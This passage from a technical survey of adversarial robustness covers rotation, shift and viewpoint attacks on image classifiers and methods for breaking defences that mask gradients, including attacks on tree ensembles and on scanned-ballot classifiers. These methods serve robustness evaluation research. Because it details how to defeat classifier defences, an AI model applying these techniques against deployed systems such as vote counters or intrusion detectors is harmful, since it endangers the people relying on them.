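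In pixel space, by contrast, the PGD restarts of Mądry and colleagues ended at very similar losses. Engstrom and colleagues suggest that local maxima are such an obstacle for rotations and shifts because the search space has few dimensions. A pixel search can adjust thousands of values, so when changing some of them no longer raises the loss, changing others probably still can, whereas a spatial search has only three parameters. The low dimension also makes a grid search feasible. Trying just two values for every pixel of an MNIST digit would take 2⁷⁸⁴ (about 10²³⁶) images.

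A gradient search with many random starts would find more failures, since each start is a random try, so the comparison doesn't show that gradients are useless for this problem. But the results give little reason to run 200 steps from each start when the same computation could test many more settings.

### Networks trained to resist pixel changes

Adversarial training in an ℓ∞ ball does little to protect CIFAR-10 classifiers against rotations and shifts. Under a grid search over these transformations, an adversarially trained network scored 6.0%, compared with 2.8% for a normally trained one, and its accuracy on unaltered images was twelve points lower. On MNIST, adversarial training reduced accuracy under the grid search from 26.0% to 1.2%.

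Most of the harm on MNIST seems to come from shifts. Against a grid of rotations alone, the adversarially trained network did about as well as the ordinary one (72.0% compared with 71.0%), but against shifts alone it scored 34.1%, compared with 89.8% for the ordinary network. Engstrom and colleagues don't explain the difference. Under gradient search, the adversarially trained network scored 81.2% and the ordinary one 79.8%, so a tester who used only that method would have ranked them in the wrong order.

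Engstrom and colleagues then combined the two kinds of attack by running PGD in an ℓ∞ ball on images already rotated and shifted. The combined loss in accuracy was roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone. If both attacks exploited the same weakness, we would expect the second to add less once the first had succeeded, so the result suggests that they exploit largely separate weaknesses. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that a better definition of "similar" images should allow rotations, shifts and small pixel changes together.

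### Is missing information to blame?

Rotating or shifting an image pushes part of it out of the frame, so the network might fail because part of the object is missing. To test this, Engstrom and colleagues put a black border around every image, wide enough that nothing would leave the frame, and trained new networks on the padded images. A grid search over rotations and shifts still reduced accuracy to 6.6% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it reduced accuracy to 15.4%, compared with 31.4% under the same search without the border. Missing information therefore can't be the main cause of the failures.

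Cropping seems to account for some of the accuracy lost to shifts on CIFAR-10. Against shifts alone, accuracy was 83.4% with the border and 66.2% without it. Against rotations, accuracy was lower with the border (12.4%) than without it (24.7%).

The black areas at the edges could also cause errors. Engstrom and colleagues filled them with a mirror image of the nearby picture instead, and the grid reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 5.4%, compared with 8.1% for black filling in the same set of runs. So the black areas did not cause the drop, but the filling did matter for networks trained on rotated and shifted images. One network trained with black filling scored 59.9% under the grid with black filling and 40.6% with mirror filling. Training on both kinds of filling gave 57.0% with black and 52.6% with mirror. The first network's robustness depended partly on the filling used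 in training, so a test with only that filling would have overstated it.

### Augmentation, worst-of-10 training and voting

The simplest defence is augmentation, applying a random rotation and shift to each training image. It raised grid accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 2.8% to 58.9%. On ImageNet, it raised grid accuracy only from 31.4% to 32.9% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. Ordinary ImageNet training already included random cropping, a mild form of augmentation. Without it, grid accuracy was 16.5%.

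Engstrom and colleagues got better results by adapting adversarial training. Ideally, the trainer would find the worst rotation and shift for every training image, but gradient search doesn't find it and a full grid search would make training hundreds of times slower. They instead used the worst-of-10 attacker, which tries ten random rotations and shifts of each image, and updated the network on the one with the highest loss. This requires ten forward passes and one backward pass instead of one of each, which makes training about six times slower.

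Voting does not change the network. At test time, the program applies several random rotations of up to 15° and shifts of up to 5% to the input, classifies each version and returns the most common label. Each added version increases the computation needed to classify an image. The table shows how these defences performed, alone and together. "Wider range" means that training used angles of up to 40° and shifts of up to about 13%, which is more than the attacker may use.

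| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | CIFAR-10, grid with voting | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid | ImageNet, grid with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 2.82% | 7.85% | 75.96% | 31.42% | 40.21% |
| Augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 69.65% | 65.96% | 32.90% | 44.46% |
| Worst of 10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 77.33% | 76.14% | 52.76% | 56.45% |
| Worst of 10, wider range | 91.00% | 71.15% | 81.52% | 74.64% | 50.23% | 56.23% |

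Combining worst-of-10 training with voting raised grid accuracy from 26% to 98% on MNIST, from 3% to 82% on CIFAR-10, and from 31% to 56% on ImageNet. Most of the ImageNet gain came from the training. Augmentation and worst-of-10 training draw from the same range of rotations and shifts, so the 20-point difference between them on ImageNet comes from choosing the hardest of ten samples.

Voting works only with a network that already classifies rotated images well. It lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unaltered images from 92.6% to 80.4%, and the ordinary MNIST network's grid accuracy from 26.0% to 18.8%. One likely reason is that voting can rotate an attacked image even further, for example from 30° to 45°.

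All of these figures come from a finite grid, so they don't guarantee anything about the settings between its points. Such a guarantee would require a certificate for rotation.

### Searching over camera positions

Objects in the world also turn in depth, which shows the camera a different side of them. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, searched for camera positions from which a classifier fails. They first trained a neural radiance field for each object, which is a network that learns the object's three-dimensional appearance from photographs and can render it from new positions. A viewpoint v consists of three rotation angles and three shifts of the camera, with limits meant to keep the object recognisable. The attack looks for a distribution p(v) over viewpoints that solves

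$$\max_{p(v)}\; \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p}\big[L(f(R(v)), y)\big] + \lambda\, H(p)$$

Here R(v) is the rendered image, L(f(R(v)), y) is the classifier's loss on it, and H(p) is the entropy of the distribution p, a measure of its spread. The entropy term favours a wide range of bad viewpoints over a single one, because nobody can place a real camera exactly.

The renderer is differentiable, but computing the gradient through it for one 400 × 400 pixel image would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate a search direction from losses alone. In each of 100 rounds, they draw 50 viewpoints from a distribution and shift it towards those with high loss.

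They tested this on 100 3D computer models of everyday objects. A random viewpoint fooled ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, 54% of the time and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, 48% of the time. The viewpoint at the centre of the optimised distribution fooled them on 98% and 92% of objects, or 91% and 88% when the image came from the original computer model instead of the radiance field. These numbers don't show how much the optimisation adds to random search, because the random figure is an average over 100 viewpoints, not the worst of them. The worst of even ten random viewpoints would probably fool ResNet-50 on many more objects than a single one does.

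Dong and colleagues also filmed eight real objects from near the viewpoints that the attack found. ResNet-50 misclassified seven of them in 81% to 100% of the video frames, but classified the eighth, an orange, correctly in every frame. They then rendered 10,000 images from viewpoints optimised against ResNet-50 and tested 40 classifiers on them. Most scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views, but the best score on these images was 49.85%. Larger models and transformers did better than others, while adversarially trained networks did not do well.

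*Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that the loss over viewpoints also has several local maxima. It argues that a distribution with a single peak can't cover them all, so a network trained against an attack that uses one may learn to resist only that attack. The paper proposes adversarial training on a more varied distribution of viewpoints.

Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AdvDreamer Unveils*, extended the search to models that combine images and text. Their program cuts the main object out of a single photograph, builds a three-dimensional version of it, turns, moves or rescales it, and puts it back into the scene. An evolutionary search, which also needs no gradients, then looks for the changes that reduce performance the most. The recognition performance of OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, two widely used image-text models, fell by 65% to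 80%. Even GPT-4o's performance fell by nearly 50% on open-ended tasks such as captioning. Flaws in the generated images could account for some of these drops. Ruan and colleagues tried to limit the problem by using a scoring model, trained on 120,000 rated examples, to penalise unnatural images.

### Tests on vision transformers and image-text models

Engstrom and colleagues tested convolutional networks, and many newer classifiers are transformers trained on far more data. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, checked whether these changes had solved the problem for shifts. They moved a 224-pixel window across a slightly larger photograph, so one edge of the scene left the frame and a new strip entered on the opposite side, as when a camera turns slightly. They measured how often the predicted label stayed the same under a random shift and under the worst one.

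| Model | Random shift, 1 pixel | Worst shift, 1 pixel | Random shift, 9 pixels | Worst shift, 9 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.50% | 86.45% | 91.60% | 69.78% |
| OpenCLIP | 94.44% | 85.37% | 90.54% | 65.25% |
| DINOv2 | 97.60% | 93.45% | 95.87% | 84.16% |

DINOv2, which learned from a huge collection of unlabelled images, is clearly more stable than ResNet-50. OpenCLIP is not, although its labels came from a different kind of classifier, which may explain part of the gap. In all three models, the worst shift changes the label far more often than a random one, so testing with random shifts understates the problem. If a shift of a single pixel can change the label, the ImageNet grid of Engstrom and colleagues, which has gaps of 12 pixels, probably misses many failures.

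A shift can also change the model's internal description of an image, which other programs may use, even when the label stays the same. Shifman and Weiss used this description to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class. With DINOv2, some one-pixel shift changed the closest match for 38% of images.

Newer transformer designs have the same weakness. Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tried all 169 shifts of up to 6 pixels in each direction on XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers. Accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smallest version and from 82.0% to 70.9% for a larger one. These shifts were cyclic, so pixels leaving on one side reappeared on the other and no information was lost. They also tested several transformers on two kinds of realistic shift. Of these models, the plain vision transformer lost the most accuracy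 when a shift moved part of the scene out of the frame, but it did better than the ordinary XCiT and two other hybrid designs under shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

The evidence on rotation is thinner and mostly concerns quarter turns, well beyond the 30° limit. In *What DINO saw* (2026), a simple classifier used DINOv2's features to label each part of an image. Turning the image by 90° reduced its score for overlap between predicted and true regions from 0.762 to 0.456, while a cyclic shift reduced it only to 0.760. *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) filmed three toy animals on a turntable and found that the scores of CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, changed significantly as the toys turned, though a change in scores need not change the label. *RotBench* (2025) found that leading image-text models couldn't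 reliably tell a 90° turn from a 270° turn, but a model that can't name the rotation could still recognise the object.

Small shifts can still fool transformers, although some of the newer models are much more stable. The finding about gradient search has been tested less. Shifman and Weiss tested lists of shifts, as did Michaeli and Soudry, while the viewpoint attacks avoided gradients because of memory use or noise. Unlike Engstrom and colleagues, none of them compared gradient search with a grid. The local maxima over viewpoints suggest that the difficulty remains, but they don't show how large it is for a transformer.

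### Newer defences

A network can also be built so that shifts have little effect. XCiT's attention layers compare channels (the separate features the network computes) by summing their products over all positions in the image. A cyclic shift reorders the positions but leaves the sum unchanged. Other layers respond to shifts, largely because they keep only some positions and so sample a shifted image differently. Michaeli and Soudry filtered out fine detail before the network discards positions, and removed the codes that mark each patch's position. The larger model scored 81.8% on unaltered images and 81.3% under the worst of the 169 shifts. Training took 487 hours instead of 69. The theory behind the design covers only cyclic shifts, but the model also did better than the other transformers under realistic shifts.

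Robustness to rotation is harder to build into a model. Some convolutional networks are exactly rotation-equivariant, meaning that rotating the input rotates their features in the same way. *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026) explains that this is difficult for transformers because their position codes break the symmetry, so it aims for the weaker property that small rotations change the codes only slightly. A thesis on the image-text model Gemma-3, *Bias Detection and Rotation-Robustness Mitigation in Vision-Language Models and Generative Image Models* (2026), claims that fine-tuning on rotated images fully corrects the model's failures under rotation. However, its evaluation uses qualitative labels, which only weakly support such a strong claim.

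Shifman and Weiss adjust the input without changing the network. Their program scores every possible crop of the image with a fixed rule and classifies only the highest-scoring crop. An image and a slightly shifted copy share most of their crops, so the program usually picks the same crop from both, even if the rule is arbitrary. For DINOv2, the share of labels that stayed the same under the worst one-pixel shift rose from 93.5% to 98.8%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. At 9 pixels, the share rose from 84.2% to 89.5%.

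*Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to rotations and viewpoints. Like voting, its method produces several versions of the input, but it classifies only the one that looks most typical. CLIP and the image generator Stable Diffusion score how typical each version looks. On computer models of objects, a classifier based on CLIP scored 12.0% on the worst viewpoints without the method and 62.0% with it. On CIFAR-10 images rotated in steps of 45°, the method helped about as much as augmentation. A small network scored 72.0% with augmentation alone, 72.1% with the new method alone and 73.2% with both.

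The method needs no retraining, but generating and scoring every candidate takes a lot of computation, so Singhal and colleagues suggest using it only on images that need it. In a preliminary test, they distinguished upright images from rotated ones with 95% accuracy by comparing each image's score with those of copies rotated 90° in either direction.

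## Defences whose gradients mislead the attack

A standard attack can also miss adversarial examples that lie inside the ball it searches. PGD and three of the four attacks in AutoAttack use the gradient to choose a direction, so a model whose gradients are zero, random or misleading can pass the test without being robust. Many published defences have passed in this way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

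### Three ways to lose the gradient

Some defences shatter the gradient by adding a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose a program rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels before passing the image to the classifier. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. The classifier may still be as easy to fool as before.

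To attack such a model, let g be the added step and f the classifier behind it. The attacker runs g normally to get the prediction, but replaces it with a differentiable stand-in when computing the gradient. Most such steps hardly change how the image looks, so the simplest stand-in is a function that returns its input unchanged and has a derivative of 1. The attacker then uses

$$\nabla_x L(f(g(x)), y) \approx \nabla_u L(f(u), y)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

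The attacker computes g(x), finds the gradient of the loss at that point, applies the resulting step to x and repeats. The direction is only roughly right, but it is often good enough over many steps.

Other defences randomise the gradient, for example by resizing the image by a random amount or switching off random parts of the network at each use. Each gradient then describes one random version of the model, and a change that fools this version may not fool the next. The attacker can raise the average loss instead. If fₜ is the classifier that results from the random choice t, then

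$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f_t(x), y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f_t(x), y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L(f_{t_i}(x), y)$$

The attacker draws n random versions of the model, computes a gradient for each and steps along the average. With n = 30, each step takes 30 times as much computation, but the random parts of the gradients largely cancel.

Gradients can also vanish or explode when a defence passes the image through a long calculation, such as a search for the most similar image that a generative model can produce. The gradient of the whole calculation is the product of the derivatives of its stages, so if each of 50 stages halves the gradient, the product is about 10⁻¹⁵. A stand-in for the whole calculation may work here too. Alternatively, the attacker can search over inputs z to the generative model, which produces an image h(z) from each. If the defence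 leaves these images almost unchanged, the attacker only needs the derivative of h, not that of the defence's calculation.

Athalye and colleagues found no gradient masking in two of the defences they examined, one of which was adversarial training as Mądry and colleagues proposed it. Designers often tested later defences with their own adaptive attacks, but these attacks could also be too weak. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen such defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). They concluded that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it.

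### Signs of a misleading gradient

Attacks that only query the model can check whether such a defence works, because they do not use its gradients. Square Attack, the query-based part of AutoAttack, pushes the pixels in a random square to the edge of the allowed range and keeps the change if the loss rises. Boundary Attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps, keeping only the steps that leave the label wrong.

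The one-pixel attack describes each possible change with five numbers, two for a pixel's position and three for its new colour. An evolutionary search, which doesn't use gradients, combines candidates and keeps those that most reduce the score of the correct label. Since the chosen pixel may take any colour, most of the resulting images lie outside an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255, so the attack also tests for weaknesses that a standard ℓ∞ attack excludes.

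An attacker who knows the gradient can also make queries. So if a query-based attack finds more adversarial examples than PGD in the same ball, PGD is missing some, and gradient masking is a likely reason. Masking is also likely if examples built against another model fool the defended model more often than examples built against it directly.

Varying the budget provides two more checks. A larger ball contains every smaller one with the same centre, so accuracy should not rise as the budget grows. At an ℓ∞ budget of 255/255, the ball contains every possible image, including images of other classes, so a working attack should reduce accuracy to 0%.

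Another common sign of misleading gradients is that a single gradient step does more damage than many small ones, but this can also happen because the small steps are too small. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, found this pattern in small neural networks that detect phishing and network intrusions. They measured each feature in standard deviations, allowed changes of up to 0.3, and averaged accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3. On the intrusion data, average accuracy was 0.713 after a single full-sized step. After ten steps of PGD, it was 0.761 with a step size of 0.01, 0.724 with 0.02 and 0.679 with 0.05.

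PGD's weakness, which they attribute to clipping at the edge of the ball, is more simply explained by its step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, so PGD could not use most of the larger budgets. Ten steps of 0.02 reach 0.2, and ten steps of 0.05 can cover the full 0.3, which is where PGD overtook the single step. The network's gradients were usable, but the attack was badly set up.

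### Zero gradients in ballot classifiers

Gradient masking can occur without any defence. In *Busting the Paper Ballot*, Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) trained six kinds of classifier to decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a scanned ballot. One was ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, which they trained once on clearly blank or filled bubbles and once on a larger set that also contained artificial borderline marks. They then attacked 1,000 correctly classified bubbles, half of them blank.

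Against the network trained with borderline marks, PGD left 16.6% accuracy at every budget from 4/255 to 255/255, with or without momentum. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss was a weaker attack, and accuracy under it rose from 16.8% at 4/255 to 64.7% at 16/255. These results show two of the signs described above. Accuracy rose with the budget under Auto-PGD, and it stayed above 0% under PGD even at 255/255, where the attacker could produce any image.

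Mahmood and colleagues traced the problem to rounding. For one filled mark, the network's logits were 49.218 for "marked" and −48.582 for "blank". The probability of "blank" is then about e⁻⁹⁷·⁸, or 3 × 10⁻⁴³. This is below 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸, the smallest number that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision, and the program rounded it to zero. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the correct ones, so it came out as

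$$(1, 0) - (1, 0) = (0, 0)$$

Every earlier layer multiplies this zero by its own derivative, so the gradient at the image is also zero. A similar-looking mark had logits of 18.516 and −18.059. Its probability of "blank" was about 10⁻¹⁶, which the program could store, and its gradient was not zero. The network was therefore hardest to attack where it was most confident. When ResNet-20 was trained only on clear bubbles, all 1,000 bubbles tested for this problem gave a zero gradient at the first step.

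The remedy was to attack the logits directly. Croce and Hein's alternative loss divides a difference between logits by the gap between the largest and the third-largest, so it can't be used on a two-class model, which has no third logit. Mahmood and colleagues kept only the difference between the wrong logit and the correct one. Its derivatives with respect to the two logits are 1 and −1, however confident the network is. The table shows ResNet-20's accuracy under Auto-PGD with both losses.

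| Training images | Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With borderline marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| With borderline marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clear bubbles only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear bubbles only | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |

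Both networks masked their gradients, but only one was fragile at small perturbation budgets. The network trained on clear bubbles kept 100% accuracy at 8/255 even under the better loss, so masking can make a measurement unreliable without the model being weak. That network would still be a poor choice for counting votes, because its accuracy was only 78.6% when the test set included borderline marks.

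None of these classifiers is used in real elections, and printing and scanning the altered bubbles removed much of the effect for most of the models. But an attacker may not need a high success rate. Mahmood and colleagues give the example of a race with a 2% margin in which 12% of voters make no choice. An attack that works on 10% of ballots is enough to reverse that result.

### Tree ensembles in security

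Some models have no usable gradient by construction. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a web address is longer than 50 characters. A random forest averages many trees, while XGBoost builds many small trees in sequence and adds up their outputs. The output of such a model stays constant until some feature crosses a threshold, then jumps, so its derivative is zero everywhere except at the thresholds, where it doesn't exist.

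A tester might try to estimate the gradient from queries. An attack called ZOO does this by changing one feature at a time by a small amount δ:

$$\hat g_j = \frac{L(x+\delta e_j,\, y) - L(x, y)}{\delta}$$

Here eⱼ is a list with 1 in position j and 0 elsewhere. If the small change crosses no threshold, the two losses are equal and the estimate is zero. ZOO does not need the model's gradient but fails for the same reason as PGD, so testers using a query-based attack must also check how the attack chooses its direction.

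Rajhans and Khawarev compared ZOO with Square Attack and HopSkipJump. HopSkipJump uses only labels to find the decision boundary and estimate its direction. The table shows accuracy averaged over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, so a score near the original accuracy means the attack had almost no effect.

| Data | Model | Accuracy before attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
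|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| Phishing sites | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.805 | 0.793 |
| Network intrusions | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
| Network intrusions | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.844 | 0.184 |
| Encrypted traffic | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |
| Encrypted traffic | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.619 | 0.492 |

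On the phishing-site dataset, XGBoost looks more robust than the random forest under ZOO but much less robust under Square Attack. When Rajhans and Khawarev increased ZOO's steps from 20 to 200, the error remained, with XGBoost's score still at 0.920 in that set of runs. Even with 20 steps, ZOO uses 980 queries per input at each budget on this dataset, compared with 150 for Square Attack.

Adversarial training is still possible for trees with examples from a query-based attack. Adding Square Attack examples equal to 25% of the training set raised XGBoost's score on phishing sites under the same attack from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. Its score under ZOO fell from 0.977 to 0.928, so testing with ZOO alone would have made the retraining look harmful. Retraining lowered the random forest's score on phishing sites under Square Attack from 0.769 to 0.720.

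These tests used public datasets and models trained for the study, so they don't measure the robustness of any security product. Many of the attacked inputs may also be impossible in practice. Most of the phishing features, such as whether a page contains a certain kind of link, take only two or three values, so an attacker cannot change them by 0.3 standard deviations. The results are stronger evidence that ZOO is a bad test for boosted trees than that phishing sites could evade detection this way.

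### AutoAttack's record

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from recent papers. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. Many of the original evaluations had therefore missed adversarial examples that a fixed set of attacks could find.

For ordinary adversarially trained models, later attacks have improved little on AutoAttack in the ℓ∞ ball. Scionis and colleagues built new sets of attacks and tested them on 13 defences they had not used to choose the attacks. They scored each set by how close its curve of accuracy against budget came to the lowest curve from all the attacks in their pool. A perfect match scored 100%. Limited to 12,000 queries, their sets matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 defences in the ℓ1 norm, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. But AutoAttack's ℓ∞ scores were between 98.29% and 99.65%,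 which leaves little room for improvement, while its lowest ℓ2 score was 93.67%.

These scores compare AutoAttack only with other general-purpose attacks, and most of the defences were conventional adversarially trained networks. The larger errors have come from unusual designs, such as the one Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed in *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*. Their defence gives a network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. It scored well against AutoAttack, and attacks on it produced changes that looked like the target class, which researchers often take as a sign of real robustness.

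*Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) showed that a defence's randomness and its rule for combining predictions were masking its gradients. Standard adaptive techniques, including averaging over the randomness, reduced robust accuracy at ε = 8/255 from 62% to below 15% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to below 15% on CIFAR-100. So an attack that makes meaningful-looking changes to an image has not necessarily found the worst case.

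### Dummy classes and the wrong test of success

A defence can mislead AutoAttack even if its gradients are accurate. In 2024, Wang, Liu and colleagues proposed adding a "dummy" class for every real one, so that a classifier for K classes has 2K logits and class y is paired with class y + K. The network learns to put clean images of a cat in "cat" and attacked ones in "dummy cat". A final rule then converts "dummy cat" to "cat", so either answer counts as correct.

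Dummy classes are meant to relax ordinary adversarial training, which forces a clean image and its attacked version into the same class. The change seemed to improve both clean accuracy and robustness. A dummy-class network scored 88.8% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 58.6% under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, while the leaderboard models described earlier averaged 87.5% and 53.4%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, argue that the AutoAttack figure is far too high because the attack pursues the wrong goal. For an ordinary classifier with logits z, an attack succeeds when the correct logit is no longer the largest:

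$$z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i < 0$$

With dummy classes, an attack only changes the final label if some other class beats both the correct class and its partner:

$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) - \max_{i \notin \{y,\, y+K\}} z_i < 0$$

Suppose an image of a cat has logits of 5 for "cat", 3 for "dummy cat" and 2 for "dog", the highest of the remaining classes. An attack changes them to 1, 6 and 3. The "cat" logit minus the highest other logit is now 1 − 6 = −5, so the attack has met its goal. But the defence counts "dummy cat" as "cat", and the higher of those two logits exceeds the "dog" logit by 6 − 3 = 3, so the final label is still "cat". Training has made shifting from "cat" to "dummy cat" the easiest way to meet the attack's goal, so the gradient points in that direction.

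The result is inflated because the evaluation used the first test to guide the search and the second to score the outcome. If it had also scored with the first test, it would have counted every "dummy cat" as an error and the defence would have looked weak. Scoring with the second test is right because it matches how the classifier is used. The mistake was treating the failed search as evidence that no harmful change existed.

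The new attack, DAWA, therefore tries to lower both logits. At each step it raises the loss

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{z}{s},\, y\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}\!\left(\frac{z}{s},\, y+K\right), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+e^{-c\,(z_y - z_{y+K})}}$$

CE is cross-entropy, and s is the gap between the two largest logits. Dividing by s keeps the probabilities away from 0 and 1, which avoids the rounding problem in the ballot classifiers. The weight α focuses the attack on whichever logit is larger, "cat" or "dummy cat". If "cat" is far ahead, α is close to 1 and the attack mainly lowers "cat". As the gap narrows, the attack shifts towards lowering "dummy cat". The constant c sets how sharply the weight shifts, and a moderate value worked better than a sudden switch between the two goals. The attack treats s and α as constants when it computes the gradient.

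Yu and colleagues tested networks that combined dummy classes with three forms of adversarial training. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The longer version of DAWA also targets specific wrong classes.

| Adversarial training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack, 4,900 steps | DAWA, 100 steps | DAWA, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.81% | 62.71% | 58.61% | 32.01% | 29.52% |
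| MART | 80.65% | 57.81% | 50.18% | 40.65% | 39.83% |
| Consistency | 89.51% | 63.80% | 57.18% | 34.04% | 31.32% |

DAWA halved the robust accuracy of the first network, and within three steps it had lowered its accuracy more than the full AutoAttack had. It also reversed the ranking, so the MART network, which had looked the least robust under AutoAttack, was the most robust under DAWA. Results on CIFAR-100 were similar, with the first network's robust accuracy falling from 25.20% under AutoAttack to 10.55% under DAWA.

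The usual comparison between gradient and query-based attacks would not have revealed this problem, because Square Attack, the query-based attack in AutoAttack, has the same objective as the gradient attacks and can also stop at the dummy class. Finding the failure required an adaptive attack that accounted for how the defence turns logits into a label.

### Reinforcement learning as a defence

The same checks help assess a recent claim about reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) applies it to image classifiers. For each training image, the program picks a label, half the time at random and otherwise from the network's predicted probabilities. It gives a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise, and the update makes rewarded labels more likely.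 Under PGD, a six-layer network trained this way had 55.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.0% for the same network with ordinary training. Its clean accuracy was only about two percentage points lower.

Zou and colleagues also used other attacks and combined both kinds of training with adversarial training. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Ordinary | Reward | Ordinary + adversarial | Reward + adversarial |
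|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 15.42% | 16.71% | 24.87% | 36.27% |
| Square Attack | 11.60% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |
| PGD examples from the ordinary network | 5.81% | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| PGD examples from the ordinary + adversarial network | 7.18% | 7.92% | 5.74% | 22.56% |
| PGD examples from the reward + adversarial network | 43.15% | 42.69% | 44.86% | 46.91% |

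PGD used a Euclidean budget of 7, fourteen times the leaderboard's usual 0.5. Auto-PGD probably had a smaller budget, because it left the ordinary network with higher accuracy than PGD did. Its results can therefore be compared across each row but not with the PGD rows. The Square Attack scores may be cumulative, because AutoAttack normally runs Square Attack only on images for which the earlier attacks failed.

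For reward training alone, the evidence points to gradient masking. The reward-trained network's lead over the ordinary network shrinks from 51 percentage points under PGD to about one under Auto-PGD and less than one under Square Attack. Examples built against the ordinary network reduce the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8.3%, so adversarial examples exist for most images and PGD fails to find them. Zou and colleagues reach the same conclusion and measure the cause. In the ordinary network, successive PGD gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, so they pointed in much the same direction. In the reward-trained network, the similarity fell to about −0.2, so successive steps partly undid each other. The gradients were also about one sixth as long as in the ordinary network.

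The network that combines the defence with adversarial training is harder to judge because it still masks its gradients. It has the highest accuracy of the four networks in every row except the first, and Zou and colleagues describe the two methods as complementary. But PGD with full access to the network left it with 46.9% accuracy, while examples built against the ordinary adversarially trained network left it with only 22.6%. An attack with full access should do at least as well as one transferred from another model, so the PGD figure greatly overstates the network's robustness. The AutoAttack results may too.

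Some of the improvement is probably real. On examples built against the ordinary network, the combined network scored 30.9% and the ordinary adversarially trained one 9.5%. The attack didn't use gradients from either of these networks, so masking can't directly explain the difference. The difference could still be misleading if adversarial examples transfer less well to a network trained by a different method.

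The comparison also favours reward training in two ways. The adversarial training used single gradient steps with a budget of only 3/255, and under PGD it gave the ordinary network no advantage. The reward-trained networks also had 2,000 passes through the training data, compared with 100 for ordinary training. A fairer test would use stronger adversarial training and the same amount of training for both. It would also need an adaptive attack on the combined network, such as one that averages gradients over small random changes to the image and starts from examples that already fool another model. If the lead over ordinary adversarial training survived that attack, it would be good evidence of real robustness.

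*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) deliberately controls the direction of the gradient by training a network so that the gradient at each early layer points along that layer's input. At the first layer, following the gradient then mainly scales the whole image up or down, which rarely changes what it shows. The paper reports accuracy under Auto-PGD up to 15.2% higher than with adversarial training. Its theory covers only changes small enough for the loss to be nearly linear, and the alignment falls from about 0.93 on training images to 0.54 on test images, where 1 is perfect. The tests include Square Attack, which is a useful check for gradient masking. An adaptive attack that removes the part of the gradient pointing along the image and follows the rest would test for it more directly.

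## Distortions a robust classifier was not trained on

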